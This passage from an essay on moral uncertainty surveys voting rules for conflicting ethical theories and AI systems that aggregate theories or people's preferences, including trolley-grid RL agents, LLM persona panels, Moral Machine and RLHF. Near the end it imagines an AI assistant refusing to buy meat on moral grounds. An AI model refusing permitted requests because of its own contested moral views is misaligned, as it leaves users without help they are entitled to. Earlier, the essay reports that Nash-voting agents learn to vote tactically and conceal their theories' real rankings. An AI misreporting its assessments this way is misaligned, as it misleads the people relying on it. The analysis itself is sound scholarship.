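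Nehring compares this to giving equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about, and doubts that ignorance justifies the calculation in either case. One of his examples, adapted to Alice's choice, shows how much the equal steps can matter. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of the lenient view and lists a hundred ways to waste part of the money. Both views rank these below buying four nets, but the demanding view ranks them above the dinner. The dinner's average place is now 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 102 = 2.01, and the average place of four nets is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99. Under the basic Borda rule, which favours the lower average, she should buy the nets.

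But adding wasteful options to her list doesn't make malaria any worse.

### What a bare ranking can support

The argument from ignorance also requires amounts to exist. A merely ordinal theory has none, and Tarsney describes adding them as "making things up".

Such a theory does, however, rank the wrong options. If it ranks A>B>C, then choosing C is a worse mistake than choosing B. My Favourite Option ignores this difference by giving both mistakes the same loss (k = 1), while the Borda rule treats choosing C as exactly twice as bad (k = 2). The ranking itself implies only that k is greater than 1.

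That is sometimes enough. If the same k applies to every theory, an option that is more likely than another both to rank first and to rank in the top two has a lower expected loss for every k above 1. The retrial passes this test against acquittal, since it is more likely to rank first (34 per cent to 31 per cent) and more likely to rank in the top two (100 per cent to 65 per cent). It narrowly fails against conviction, which is one percentage point more likely to rank first. In Alice's case, the test rules out three nets but doesn't decide between four nets and the dinner.

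Even this test assumes that choosing an option at a given place in the true theory's ranking is equally bad whichever theory is true. Without a common unit, the person has no basis for that assumption. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* examines what follows if we represent theories that only rank options without adding any information about amounts. The decision rules that still work are so permissive that they generally prohibit only weakly dominated options. An option is weakly dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Each of Julia's verdicts is the best option on one of her theories, so she could choose any of them.

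One might defend My Favourite Option by arguing that moral theories have only right and wrong in common. Tarsney considers the hypothesis that the essential task of a moral theory is to classify options as permissible or impermissible. If this is correct, and a rule may use only information that every theory supplies, My Favourite Option is more or less the only rule available. Another hypothesis is that the essential task is to rank options, which would allow other voting rules. Tarsney doesn't try to settle which is correct.

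If every theory only separated right options from wrong ones, the choice of rule would hardly matter. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) considers programs that rank labels, such as topics for a news article, when each label is either relevant or irrelevant. It proves that a program minimizes the expected number of misordered pairs by sorting the labels by their probability of being relevant. Similarly, a person who measures moral error by the number of misordered pairs should sort her options by their probability of being permissible. My Favourite Option chooses the first option in this order. The Borda rule gives the same order because, under its official scoring, each theory gives every permissible option exactly n points more than every impermissible one, where n is the number of options.

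But many theories do rank wrong acts. If a person thinks murder may be much worse than a white lie, it would be strange for her to ignore this because another theory she is considering makes no such distinction.

Nehring proposes a way to use rankings without assigning amounts to places. For each pair of options, take the probability that one is better and subtract the probability that the other is. One option *ordinally dominates* another if it has a higher margin against every option on the list. Julia's verdicts have these margins, in percentage points:

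| Option | Against conviction | Against retrial | Against acquittal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Retrial | +30 | 0 | +38 |

The retrial has the higher margin in every column, so it ordinally dominates conviction. This is probably the best argument against My Favourite Option that uses only rankings. Nehring acknowledges that he can't rule out that some other fact about the rankings could outweigh ordinal dominance. Someone who cares only about doing the right thing would point to conviction's slightly higher chance of being best.

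Alice's case is harder because neither the dinner nor four nets ordinally dominates the other. The dinner has a margin of +20 against both nets options, while four nets have −20 against the dinner and +100 against three nets. The Borda rule gives equal weight to the margins against each option. Nehring allows unequal weights, and the dinner wins if the margins against three nets get less than a fifth of the total weight. He also thinks a rule should ignore comparisons with any option that every theory ranks below some alternative. Three nets are such an option, and without them Alice should go to the restaurant.

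The Borda rule can also avoid assigning amounts if we interpret its loss as a probability. The expected loss divided by the number of alternatives is the chance that a randomly picked alternative would have been better. This chance is 40 per cent for the dinner and 30 per cent for four nets. But Alice has no obvious reason to care about a randomly picked alternative, especially when it may be a way of wasting money.

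### Revising the theories instead

Rosenqvist proposes revising merely ordinal theories so that they fit expected choiceworthiness, which avoids the search for a rule. He also defends the proposal on pragmatic grounds, arguing that every extension of expected choiceworthiness makes the resulting view more complicated and harder to apply.

Tarsney finds a similar idea implicit in earlier work by Jacob Ross and Sepielli. On this view, it is irrational to have any credence in a theory whose rankings of risky options violate the standard axioms of expected utility. Theories that satisfy the axioms do measure how much better one option is than another, so the problem of merely ordinal theories would disappear. Tarsney objects that philosophers have long and vigorously debated these axioms, so it is hard to maintain that anyone who doubts them is irrational.

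*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* offers a more direct reason to doubt merely ordinal theories. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999, or bomb a school. A merely ordinal theory can rank these options correctly, but it can't represent the smaller donation as only a little worse than the larger one and the bombing as a lot worse. The paper calls this absurd and suggests that it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence.

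The example is convincing for most moral views that people hold. A Kantian who refuses to assign numbers to murder and lying can still think that some wrongs are far more serious than others. But it doesn't follow that every theory has exact amounts, and the paper proposes an intermediate position in which an option's choiceworthiness can be a range, much as Chile has a range of latitudes. A theory can then imply that one act is much worse than another without implying exactly how much worse.

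A range of ratios is enough to settle some decisions. Suppose Alice thinks the gap between the dinner and the nets is between two and ten times as large on the demanding view as on the lenient one. Buying the nets maximizes expected choiceworthiness at any ratio above 1.5, which covers her whole range, so she should buy them. If the range were from one to three, a natural rule would permit either choice, because each would maximize it for some ratio in the range.

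Comparing theories remains difficult. In one of the paper's examples, two equally likely theories each have two acceptable sets of numbers, and the person chooses between acts A and B. If we pair the sets one way, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 4.5 or 0 and B has 1 or 2, so each act is better under one of the pairs and both are permissible. If we pair them the other way, A has 2.5 or 2 and B has 1.5 under both pairs, so only A is permissible. The two theories don't seem to determine which way of pairing is right.

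Rosenqvist's proposal therefore still requires judgment about amounts, but it bases that judgment on what is at stake. Under the Borda rule, going to dinner becomes twice as bad a mistake on the demanding view once Alice notices that she could buy three nets. If she revised the demanding view instead, she might count the children left without protection. Going to dinner would leave all eight children unprotected whether or not three nets were on her list, and buying three nets would leave two unprotected.

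## AI systems in which ethical theories vote

A person who lets her moral theories vote can work out what each one implies as she goes along, but the designer of a machine that does this has to settle much more in advance. The designer supplies a list of theories, a weight for each theory, and a method for scoring every available action on each theory. The machine rescales the scores if the theories lack a common unit, multiplies each score by its theory's weight, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

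In 2017, Kyle Bogosian proposed AI systems in which ethical theories vote, but he did not build one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, presented the first algorithms and experiments for such systems.

### Programs that learn to spend votes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in an environment and learns which ones lead to high scores. There is usually one score, but Ecoffet and Lehman use a separate one for each theory. The designer sets the credence in each theory, either from her own beliefs or by surveying the people affected.

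The simplest way to combine the scores is to weight them by credence and add them up. But when Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied a deontological theory's scores by ten, which leaves the theory unchanged, the program made different choices. They therefore adopted the principle of Proportional Say, which is related to equal say, and implemented it with a voting budget. Every theory gets the same budget, a given vote uses up the same amount of it for every theory, and each vote is weighted by the credence in the theory casting it.

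They call the resulting scheme *Nash voting*:

1. A separate neural network, or agent, represents each theory.
2. At every step, each agent casts as many votes as it likes for or against each available action.
3. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the winning action.
4. The program deducts the cost of the votes from each agent's budget, which has to last until the episode ends.

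Each agent learns by trial and error to spend its budget in the way that gets the best results according to its own theory. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The test environments are small grids based on the trolley problem. A trolley rolls towards a group of X people, where X is between 1 and 10, and the program can reach a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Diverting the trolley carries a penalty of 1 under both theories. Doing nothing carries a penalty of X under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one, which only counts harm the program causes. Under the utilitarian theory, the choice therefore matters very little when X is close to 1 and a lot when X is 10.

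Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence determined the outcome whatever X was, because each agent had only one decision to influence and no reason to save votes. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode and didn't reveal the second X in advance, the agents learned to hold back votes if little was at stake in the first.

Another environment offers a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
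|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is 10, diverting the trolley is close to the best action according to both theories, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor glitches. The agent whose theory had more credence could always outvote the other, so it voted for its favourite action. Diverting sometimes won when the agents had trained without knowing which theory they would face, because this made them less able to vote tactically.

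The theories themselves don't vote strategically. The utilitarian theory implies that pushing the man is slightly better than diverting the trolley, and that diverting it is much better than doing nothing. An agent that puts all its votes behind pushing the man conceals the second implication. Nash voting rewards agents for winning, so it brings back the strategic voting that MacAskill and colleagues could set aside. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but didn't test, that an agent could steer the program into situations where the stakes are high for a rival theory, so that the rival uses up its budget.

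A designer who has written the scores herself can simply read them, so she has little reason to build agents that might misreport them.

Budgets can also make the result depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose casting votes uses up budget equal to the square of their number, and each theory's budget equals its credence. With 60 per cent credence, the utilitarian agent can cast √0.6, or about 0.77, votes. With 40 per cent, the deontological agent can cast √0.4, or about 0.63. If the designer then splits the deontological theory into two versions with 20 per cent each, they can cast 2√0.2, or about 0.89, votes together, and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving theories equal budgets and weighting votes by credence only when the program counts them.

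### Scores without agents

Their other scheme applies a form of variance voting to the program's estimates of how well things will go after each action. It sets each theory's scale across all the situations the program meets, so a theory can still have more influence when more is at stake.

If we treat each trolley problem as a single choice, then when X is 2 the program should divert the trolley only if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above about 84 per cent. When X is 10, a credence of 37 per cent is enough. If the program instead rescaled the scores within each problem, the threshold would be 50 per cent for every X above 1. The stakes would then make no difference, as happened when Alice rescaled her two views for a single dinner.

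In the experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes and often chose the compromise, but adding an option that neither theory supports could change its choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with a value of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The program never chose doomsday, but often stopped diverting the trolley when that action was available. In the single-choice version, the credence needed to divert the trolley when X is 10 rises from 37 to 78 per cent, because the extra option changes the rescaling, as the clumsy lie did. Deleting the action would solve the problem here, but even a very unlikely third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the problem back.

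Another problem arises only when decisions come in sequence. In one grid, the program has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. A standard training method, Q-learning, scores each action as if the same theory would control the next one. The utilitarian score for lying was therefore too high, because it was calculated as if the push would follow. The program often told the lie and then voted against the push. That outcome is no better than doing nothing according to the utilitarian theory, and worse according to the deontological one. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each theory's estimates on what the combined program would do next.

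These are early results from two theories on tiny grids, with one training run per variant. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman picked the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. The experiments are good evidence about how the rules can fail, but they don't test whether a machine could recognise a moral problem outside a grid.

### Combining models of theories

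In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki applied the idea to ordinary sentences. They trained three versions of the language model DeBERTa on examples labelled as utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical, then rescaled the models' scores and added them up. They gave the three theories equal weight because surveyed philosophers divide almost evenly among consequentialism (32 per cent), deontology (31) and virtue ethics (37).

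On a test of everyday moral judgments, the combined system was right 82.3 per cent of the time, while the three separate models were right between 71.5 and 77.1 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote among the three would have been right about 84 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent, so the improvement looks like an ordinary benefit of pooling models that make different mistakes. It probably has less to do with uncertainty about which theory is true.

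It is also doubtful that the models represented the theories. The people who labelled the utilitarian examples considered only the wellbeing of the person described in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. The test measured agreement with common-sense morality, although Takeshita and colleagues turned to ethical theories partly because common sense may be wrong. Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged 16 pairs of sentences. The combined system agreed with them on 14 pairs, and Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments, agreed with them on 13. In most of their answers, the students said that neither system would be helpful as a moral adviser, because neither gives reasons.

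*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier version of the firefighting robot to study fanaticism. The robot can reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is an even chance that four people are trapped in the room on the left.

| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
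| Deontological | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **−100.99** | **−11.98** |

The robot goes right, although 99 per cent of its credence favours going left. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness lets a theory with very little credence decide the choice, however small that credence is, if the stakes are high enough. They offer two remedies. One drops the most extreme scores before averaging. The other adapts a voting method called majority judgment and uses the median score, weighted by credence. The median would send the robot left, and so would the trimmed average if the trimming removes at least 1 per cent of the credence at each end. However, using the median lets a theory with more than half of the credence decide everything.

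Szabo and colleagues define credence as a theory's support in society, and object that fanaticism undermines the "democratic" reason for consulting several theories. That objection does not apply if 0.99 is the designer's own confidence. The case then depends on whether the deontological gap between the rooms really is 9,000 times the utilitarian one. If it is, dropping the score discards accurate information about the stakes. Trimming is easier to defend as protection against a badly chosen number, which this one appears to be.

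Because Szabo and Modgil let credences differ between actions, their later robot can reject an action that every theory ranks first. In their example, two versions of utilitarianism both score the left room one unit higher than the right. But the robot's credence in the version that gives higher scores is 0.4 for the left room and 0.87 for the right, so the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses in the combined data, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault.

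For credences in the ordinary sense, I think it is a fault. A theory can't be more likely to be true of one room than of the other. The robot can predict the consequences better for one room than for the other, but that is a difference in uncertainty about facts, which belongs in the theory's scores. If the robot kept one credence per theory and averaged each theory's scores over the possible consequences, it would never choose an action that it expects to be worse than another on every theory.

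*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses no voting when a designer is willing to rank the theories by priority. In its test case, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin for someone who needs it, while an absolute prohibition favours waiting. The system follows the higher-ranked theory, however much is at stake according to the other.

### Panels of language models

In many newer systems, designers assign each theory to a copy of a language model instead of writing a score for it. They might tell one copy to reason as a consequentialist and another as a Kantian, then let the copies debate or vote. Such a panel can consider any case that someone can describe in words, but its votes depend on the model's interpretation of each theory, which may be wrong.

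*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) ran two debates about a hospital system with 32 ventilators for 58 patients. In each debate, OpenAI's o3 model played a panel of six personas, who gave opening statements and rebuttals and then voted by secret ballot on four policies. Four personas sat on both panels. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist on the first panel, and a deontologist and a legal arbiter on the second.

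Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis, breaks ties with a weighted lottery and never reallocates a ventilator already in use. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four continuing personas changed their votes:

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
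| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | One allocation, no withdrawal |

A theory's verdict shouldn't depend on who else is on the panel, though a debate can bring in relevant facts. A consequentialist, for example, should care if the legal arbiter points out a risk of lawsuits. But the consequentialist persona also produced figures for lost public trust and staff turnover that had no visible source, and Zohny calls its reasoning "adaptively convenient". Some of the personas cited studies inaccurately. Each panel debated only once, and the model's answers vary somewhat at random, so a few votes might have changed even with the same panel.

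Zohny presents the system as a way to explore arguments, which is a better use for it than making decisions. He also suggests that both panels may have chosen the same policy because the underlying model leans towards it.

Such a lean can easily decide a vote. Suppose five personas represent five equally credible theories, three of which favour option B and two option A. The underlying model prefers A, and each persona reports its theory's verdict 70 per cent of the time and the model's preference otherwise. B should win by three votes to two, but A wins if even one of the three personas that should vote for B reports the model's preference instead. If the personas err independently, this happens 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of the time.

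Using models from different companies may not help much, because their similar tendencies make them poor candidates for independent jurors. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models would divert a trolley to save lives, and one declined to answer. Six refused to push a man in front of the trolley, one declined to answer, and only Gemini would push him.

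Discussion can also push every member of a panel in the same direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After six rounds of discussion, all six became more willing to harm one person directly to help others, although the change in GPT-4.1 was reliable only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the approval scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch. The copies had no assigned theories, so the shift can't have come from models assigned utilitarianism persuading the others.

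*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether assigned ethical theories guide AI agents' behaviour. Two agents negotiated over how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent worked from texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The other either had no framework or was instructed to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. After three rounds, their final allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. But the agents with a framework didn't consistently follow it.

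Chaki and colleagues connect their results to Arrow's theorem, which they take to imply that no debate procedure can guarantee a fair outcome. The connection is loose because the theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, while these agents exchanged numerical allocations and written arguments. The experiment's standards of fairness also concern the patients, who, unlike the frameworks, have claims to treatment. An allocation could satisfy those claims even if one framework had no influence on it.

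### What the weights stand for

The systems look alike because each multiplies or counts votes, but their weights have different meanings, and this affects which defence is available.

| System | What a weight means | Who sets it | Most plausible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley programs | Credence, or a share of people surveyed | The designer | Neutrality between theories without a common unit |
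| Three DeBERTa models | Equal credence, based on a survey of philosophers | The researchers | Accuracy, if the models' errors differ |
| Firefighting robot | A theory's support in society | The people surveyed | Fairness to those people |
| Ventilator panel | One vote per persona | The researcher, by choosing the panel | None as a decision rule |

The ventilator panel mixes voters that need different treatment. A real nurse or disabled patient has a claim to be heard, but a persona that imitates one doesn't, and neither does the consequentialist voter. If the purpose is fairness, the hospital should ask the people concerned. If the purpose is to find the best policy under moral uncertainty, the hospital should assign each theory a credence and treat the nurse's experience as evidence about the facts.

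Other systems weight language models instead of moral theories. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues combine several models' moral judgments, weight each model by its estimated reliability, and adjust models that stray far from the consensus. This method has to be defended on the grounds of accuracy, and that defence fails if the models share a bias. In that case, adjusting the models that disagree would also remove the evidence of the bias.

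None of these defences relies much on compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman want their programs to find middle options, but the reason to choose such options is to hedge. Hedging requires scores that measure how bad each mistake would be, and a panel that only counts votes doesn't have them.

### What to specify and what to test

A designer should state whether a weight is a credence, a measure of reliability or a share of people. She should also state how the system compares scores between theories, and over which decisions it rescales them. She should choose the approach to moral uncertainty herself, because a language model that already leans towards an answer could pick the approach that supports it. In *MET* (2026), the model makes this choice after reading about the situation. Its options include committing to one theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximizing expected value and avoiding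 the worst harm.

If the designer uses personas, she needs to check that they represent their theories. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) found that simple instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague answers, so it gave each persona a background and a character. These details can add content that isn't in the theory. For example, its deontologist often stresses worst-case scenarios, which is an attitude to risk, not part of deontology. Training can also misrepresent a theory. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models to reason within a theory and rewards them partly for using certain keywords, so a model might learn a theory's vocabulary better than its implications.

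*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) offers a better check, with 360 statements divided evenly among utilitarian, deontological, virtue-ethical and authority-following personas. A faithful persona should disagree with about half of them, so the check catches a model that agrees with everything. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests whether a model applies an assigned stance in the same way when the wording of a case changes but the moral conflict doesn't. A panel should pass both kinds of test before anyone counts its votes.

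The designer can also test the whole system by changing something that shouldn't matter. If the weights are credences, these results are reasonable to expect:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Split a theory into two versions that agree about the case, and divide its credence between them | Same decision |
| Add an action that every theory ranks last | Same decision |
| Change the order in which the agents speak | Same decision |
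| Replace one persona on a debating panel | Other personas change their verdicts only if they learn a relevant fact |
| Raise one theory's credence and shrink the others in proportion | The new decision is no worse by that theory's standards |

Variance voting failed the second test when the doomsday action appeared. Zohny's panel seems to have failed the fourth, but only repeated debates could separate the effect of the new members from chance. Asking the model for its own verdict without any persona would also help. If the panel nearly always agrees with that verdict, the designer has probably counted one opinion several times.

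The order in which agents are listed can affect the result. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a general framework for panels in which agents discuss and vote again if a vote is inconclusive. If they run out of rounds, the first agent's answer stands. On a panel of moral theories, this rule would give the casting vote to whichever theory the programmer listed first, though it may be harmless when the agents are interchangeable copies working on a puzzle.

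A judge can have even more power. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a debate system whose designer explicitly chooses the judge's ethical framework. The choice is at least transparent, but if the judge is a utilitarian, the other theories have only an advisory role.

The panel doesn't always have to decide. *KITA AI* (2026), a system for discussing public policy, gives its agents both demographic identities and ethical frameworks, and reports a failure to agree as a finding. A designer could likewise have a system report that the panel has no settled answer, and let a person decide, whenever the recommendation changes with the voting rule or the scale. A hospital board with three days to choose a ventilator policy has time for that, but a robot in a burning building doesn't. Its designer has to choose a default in advance, and should do so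 by comparing how bad the possible mistakes would be.

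## AI systems in which the votes stand for people

Suppose a city wants software to decide who gets an ambulance first when several people call at once. On view X, the first ambulance should go to whoever stands to gain the most years of life. On view Y, everyone in danger has an equal claim, so it should go to whoever called first. Sixty per cent of residents hold X and the rest hold Y, and the designer has 60 per cent credence in X and 40 per cent in Y. If the software follows the view with more weight, it will follow X whether the weights come from the residents' views or the designer's credences.

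If the weights are credences, the software follows X because X is more likely to be correct. If they are shares of the population, it follows X because more residents chose it, and each resident has a claim to an equal say in a service that may decide whether she lives. Procedural justifications therefore apply to the residents, but not to theories, which have no claims.

Now suppose the designer reads a new argument against X and judges that she was half as likely to find such a good argument if X is true as if Y is true. Her odds on X fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which lowers her credence to about 43 per cent, so software that uses her credences should switch to Y at once. The residents' votes don't change. She can publish the argument, and if eleven of every sixty supporters of X switch to Y, X will lose the next vote by 49 to 51. But she can't change the votes herself on the ground that the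 residents ought to change their minds.

The reverse can also happen. If 25 of every 60 supporters of X leave the city, Y wins by 40 to 35, but the designer has learned nothing about which view is right, so she should keep her original credence.

Stakes also matter differently in the two cases. If the designer thinks that wrongly rejecting Y would be twice as bad as wrongly rejecting X, Y gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 against X's 0.6, and she should follow Y. The same multiplication applied to the residents would let 40 people outvote 60. That might be fair if the 40 had more to lose, but only because of what would happen to them, not because the stakes are higher according to their theory.

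People can also cheat. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds two requirements for systems built from people's preferences: voters shouldn't gain by lying or by voting several times.

### Learning how people would vote

Moral Machine is a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each question offered two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing the passengers or swerving and killing pedestrians. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a program that chooses between such outcomes:

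1. Visitors compare pairs of outcomes, which the program describes by 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally.
2. The program estimates how much weight each visitor gives to each feature.
3. It averages everyone's weights to produce a single model of society's preferences.
4. In an emergency, it scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the best.

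The averaging happens in advance because a car has no time to run a million models before a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in the last step, the outcome with the highest score wins under all the most common voting rules, including Borda. The rules give the same result only because the third step has already replaced the voters with one model, so most of the aggregation takes place in that step.

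That step doesn't quite give each person one vote, because the program infers larger weights for people who answer more consistently. Suppose two people would each choose A over B 70 per cent of the time, and a third would choose B over A 95 per cent of the time. In the model, A's advantage over B is 0.52 for each of the first two and −1.64 for the third, so B comes out ahead on average even though two of the three lean towards A. Giving the third person more influence could be sensible if the three were witnesses and consistency were a sign of reliability. It is harder to justify to claimants, because a hesitant voter is entitled to as much say as a decisive one.

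Noothigattu and colleagues argue that because nobody has a formal statement of the correct ethical principles, a machine can use people's aggregated opinions instead. This reason for the vote could support either reading. If those opinions are a substitute for the truth, the program should discount badly informed visitors, but if the program is supposed to represent the opinions, it needs a better reason than that to discount anyone. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most visitors share. The features include gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using these to decide who lives is contentious.

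The main test compared the program's choice with the Borda winner among the modelled voters. The two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging the voters' models rarely changed the result. But the test didn't measure whether the individual models were accurate. Visitors answered only about 14 questions each, and in a simulation with 20 voters, models based on 30 answers each still picked the wrong winner about 16 per cent of the time.

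It is also unclear why visitors to a website should decide for everyone a car might hit. Some of the same researchers later worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The system's few dozen voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who had a much clearer claim to a say. Many of them answered up to 100 questions.

### A parliament built from Moral Machine answers

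Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the same data to test the Borda rule. They kept the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas, and checked each answer against six principles:

| Principle | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Saving the most lives, including animals |
| Classical utilitarianism | Saving the most human lives |
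| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Saving the most years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrificing the passengers before any pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | The same, but staying on course if pedestrians die either way |
| Contractarian deontology | Saving pedestrians who are crossing legally |

A respondent's score for a principle was the percentage of her choices that clearly followed it. Kuilman and colleagues averaged these scores across respondents and gave each principle a proportional number of delegates in a parliament of 100. They also built a separate parliament from each respondent's own scores. Under the Borda rule, a delegate could give each outcome 1, 0 or −1, using 0 when its principle gave no clear answer. They compared the Borda rule with majority voting and with My Favourite Theory.

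Kuilman and colleagues judged the rules by counting how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda voting seemed to do better on average, but the count varied a lot between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle. They thought it would be misleading to discuss whether the advantage was significant, because the result depends heavily on how they had defined the principles.

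Their caution seems right. They left out virtue ethics because they couldn't formalize it well, so people who think in those terms weren't properly represented. The dilemmas offered a choice between two certain outcomes, whereas a real car would face probabilities of death and injury. A car could also misapply a principle, for example by learning that anyone halfway across a crossing is there legally. And a rule that satisfies more principles on average might still produce an unacceptable decision in a rare case.

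The study has other problems as a test of the Borda rule. With only two outcomes, there are no middle places to count, so the rule amounts to a majority vote in which delegates can abstain. The seats also depend on how many versions of a theory the researchers list. Suppose respondents follow each of three utilitarian principles in 80 per cent of their choices and each of three deontological ones in 40 per cent. The utilitarian principles then get 67 of the 100 seats (2.4/3.6). If classical utilitarianism had been the only utilitarian principle on the list, it would have got 40 seats (0.8/2.0), and the deontological principles would have held the majority with the same answers from respondents.

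Kuilman and colleagues call the averages "credences", but two groups with the same averages can differ in ways that matter for fairness. In one town, everyone might follow X in 60 per cent of their choices and Y in the rest. In another, 60 per cent of people might always follow X while the others always follow Y. Both towns would elect the same parliament. If it always followed X, everyone in the first town would often get the result they favour, but 40 per cent of people in the second would lose every time. Counting how many principles are respected doesn't show this difference, so a better measure would be how often each person gets the decision she would have made.

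### Whether people prefer the largest total

If some people are bound to lose, a designer needs to know what they would accept as a fair compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to choose between health policies that would affect three groups of equal size. In a typical case, one policy cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, and another cuts it by $51 for all three.

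Adding the benefits favours the first policy, 203 to 153. Multiplying them, as in Nash's solution to bargaining problems, favours the second, 132,651 to 10,201. Moore and colleagues call adding the utilitarian method and multiplying a contractualist one, because multiplying is meant to find a policy that all the groups could agree to.

When the two methods led to different policies, participants preferred the one produced by multiplying. Without charts, they chose that policy in 116 of 216 responses and the policy with the largest total in 37. With charts to help them compare the policies, they chose the multiplying method's policy in 67 to 76 per cent of responses.

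Participants had to pick the "best compromise", a phrase that may have steered them towards equal shares. The policies also distributed benefits, not influence over a moral question. Still, the study is some evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing to get a larger total.

That attitude makes less sense when the three columns are moral theories. Moore and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same within one person as between groups, but that the assumptions may differ. If an option scored 101, 101 and 1 under three equally credible theories on a common scale, nobody would be left with $1, and the option would have a higher expected score than one that scored 51 under each.

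### Whose views language models combine

Companies often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to score answers to predict which ones people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this amounts to an election. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the program's scores, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda scores.

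It is therefore also sensitive to extra options, as the Borda rule is. Suppose 60 per cent of the people comparing answers prefer answer A to answer B. Then the chatbot generates C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. If all pairs are equally common in the data, B now gets the highest score, just as four bed nets outscored Alice's dinner once she noticed she could also buy three. Unlike Alice's lenient view, the 60 per cent are people, and they have a complaint about the result.

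According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats conflicting answers as noisy observations of one truth, which would make the people who compare answers witnesses to that truth. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) instead treats disagreement as irreducible and seeks a principled way to combine the conflicting views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also objects that existing methods ignore whether the people comparing answers are representative. It adds that when a company trains a model on a written list of values, the list may in practice come from the company's board.

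Recent proposals differ over whose views should replace the board's. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes approaches that would give control to a representative public, while Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, focus on the people a system's decisions affect. These groups can be very different. For example, a system that allocates kidneys affects kidney patients most, but a representative sample of a country would contain few of them.

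### Representing people or being right

The best argument for a vote is probably that it can justify imposing a contested moral view on people. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its designers might be able to justify the refusal if they could prove that eating meat was wrong. Since they can't, supporters of democratic alignment want to supply the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say.

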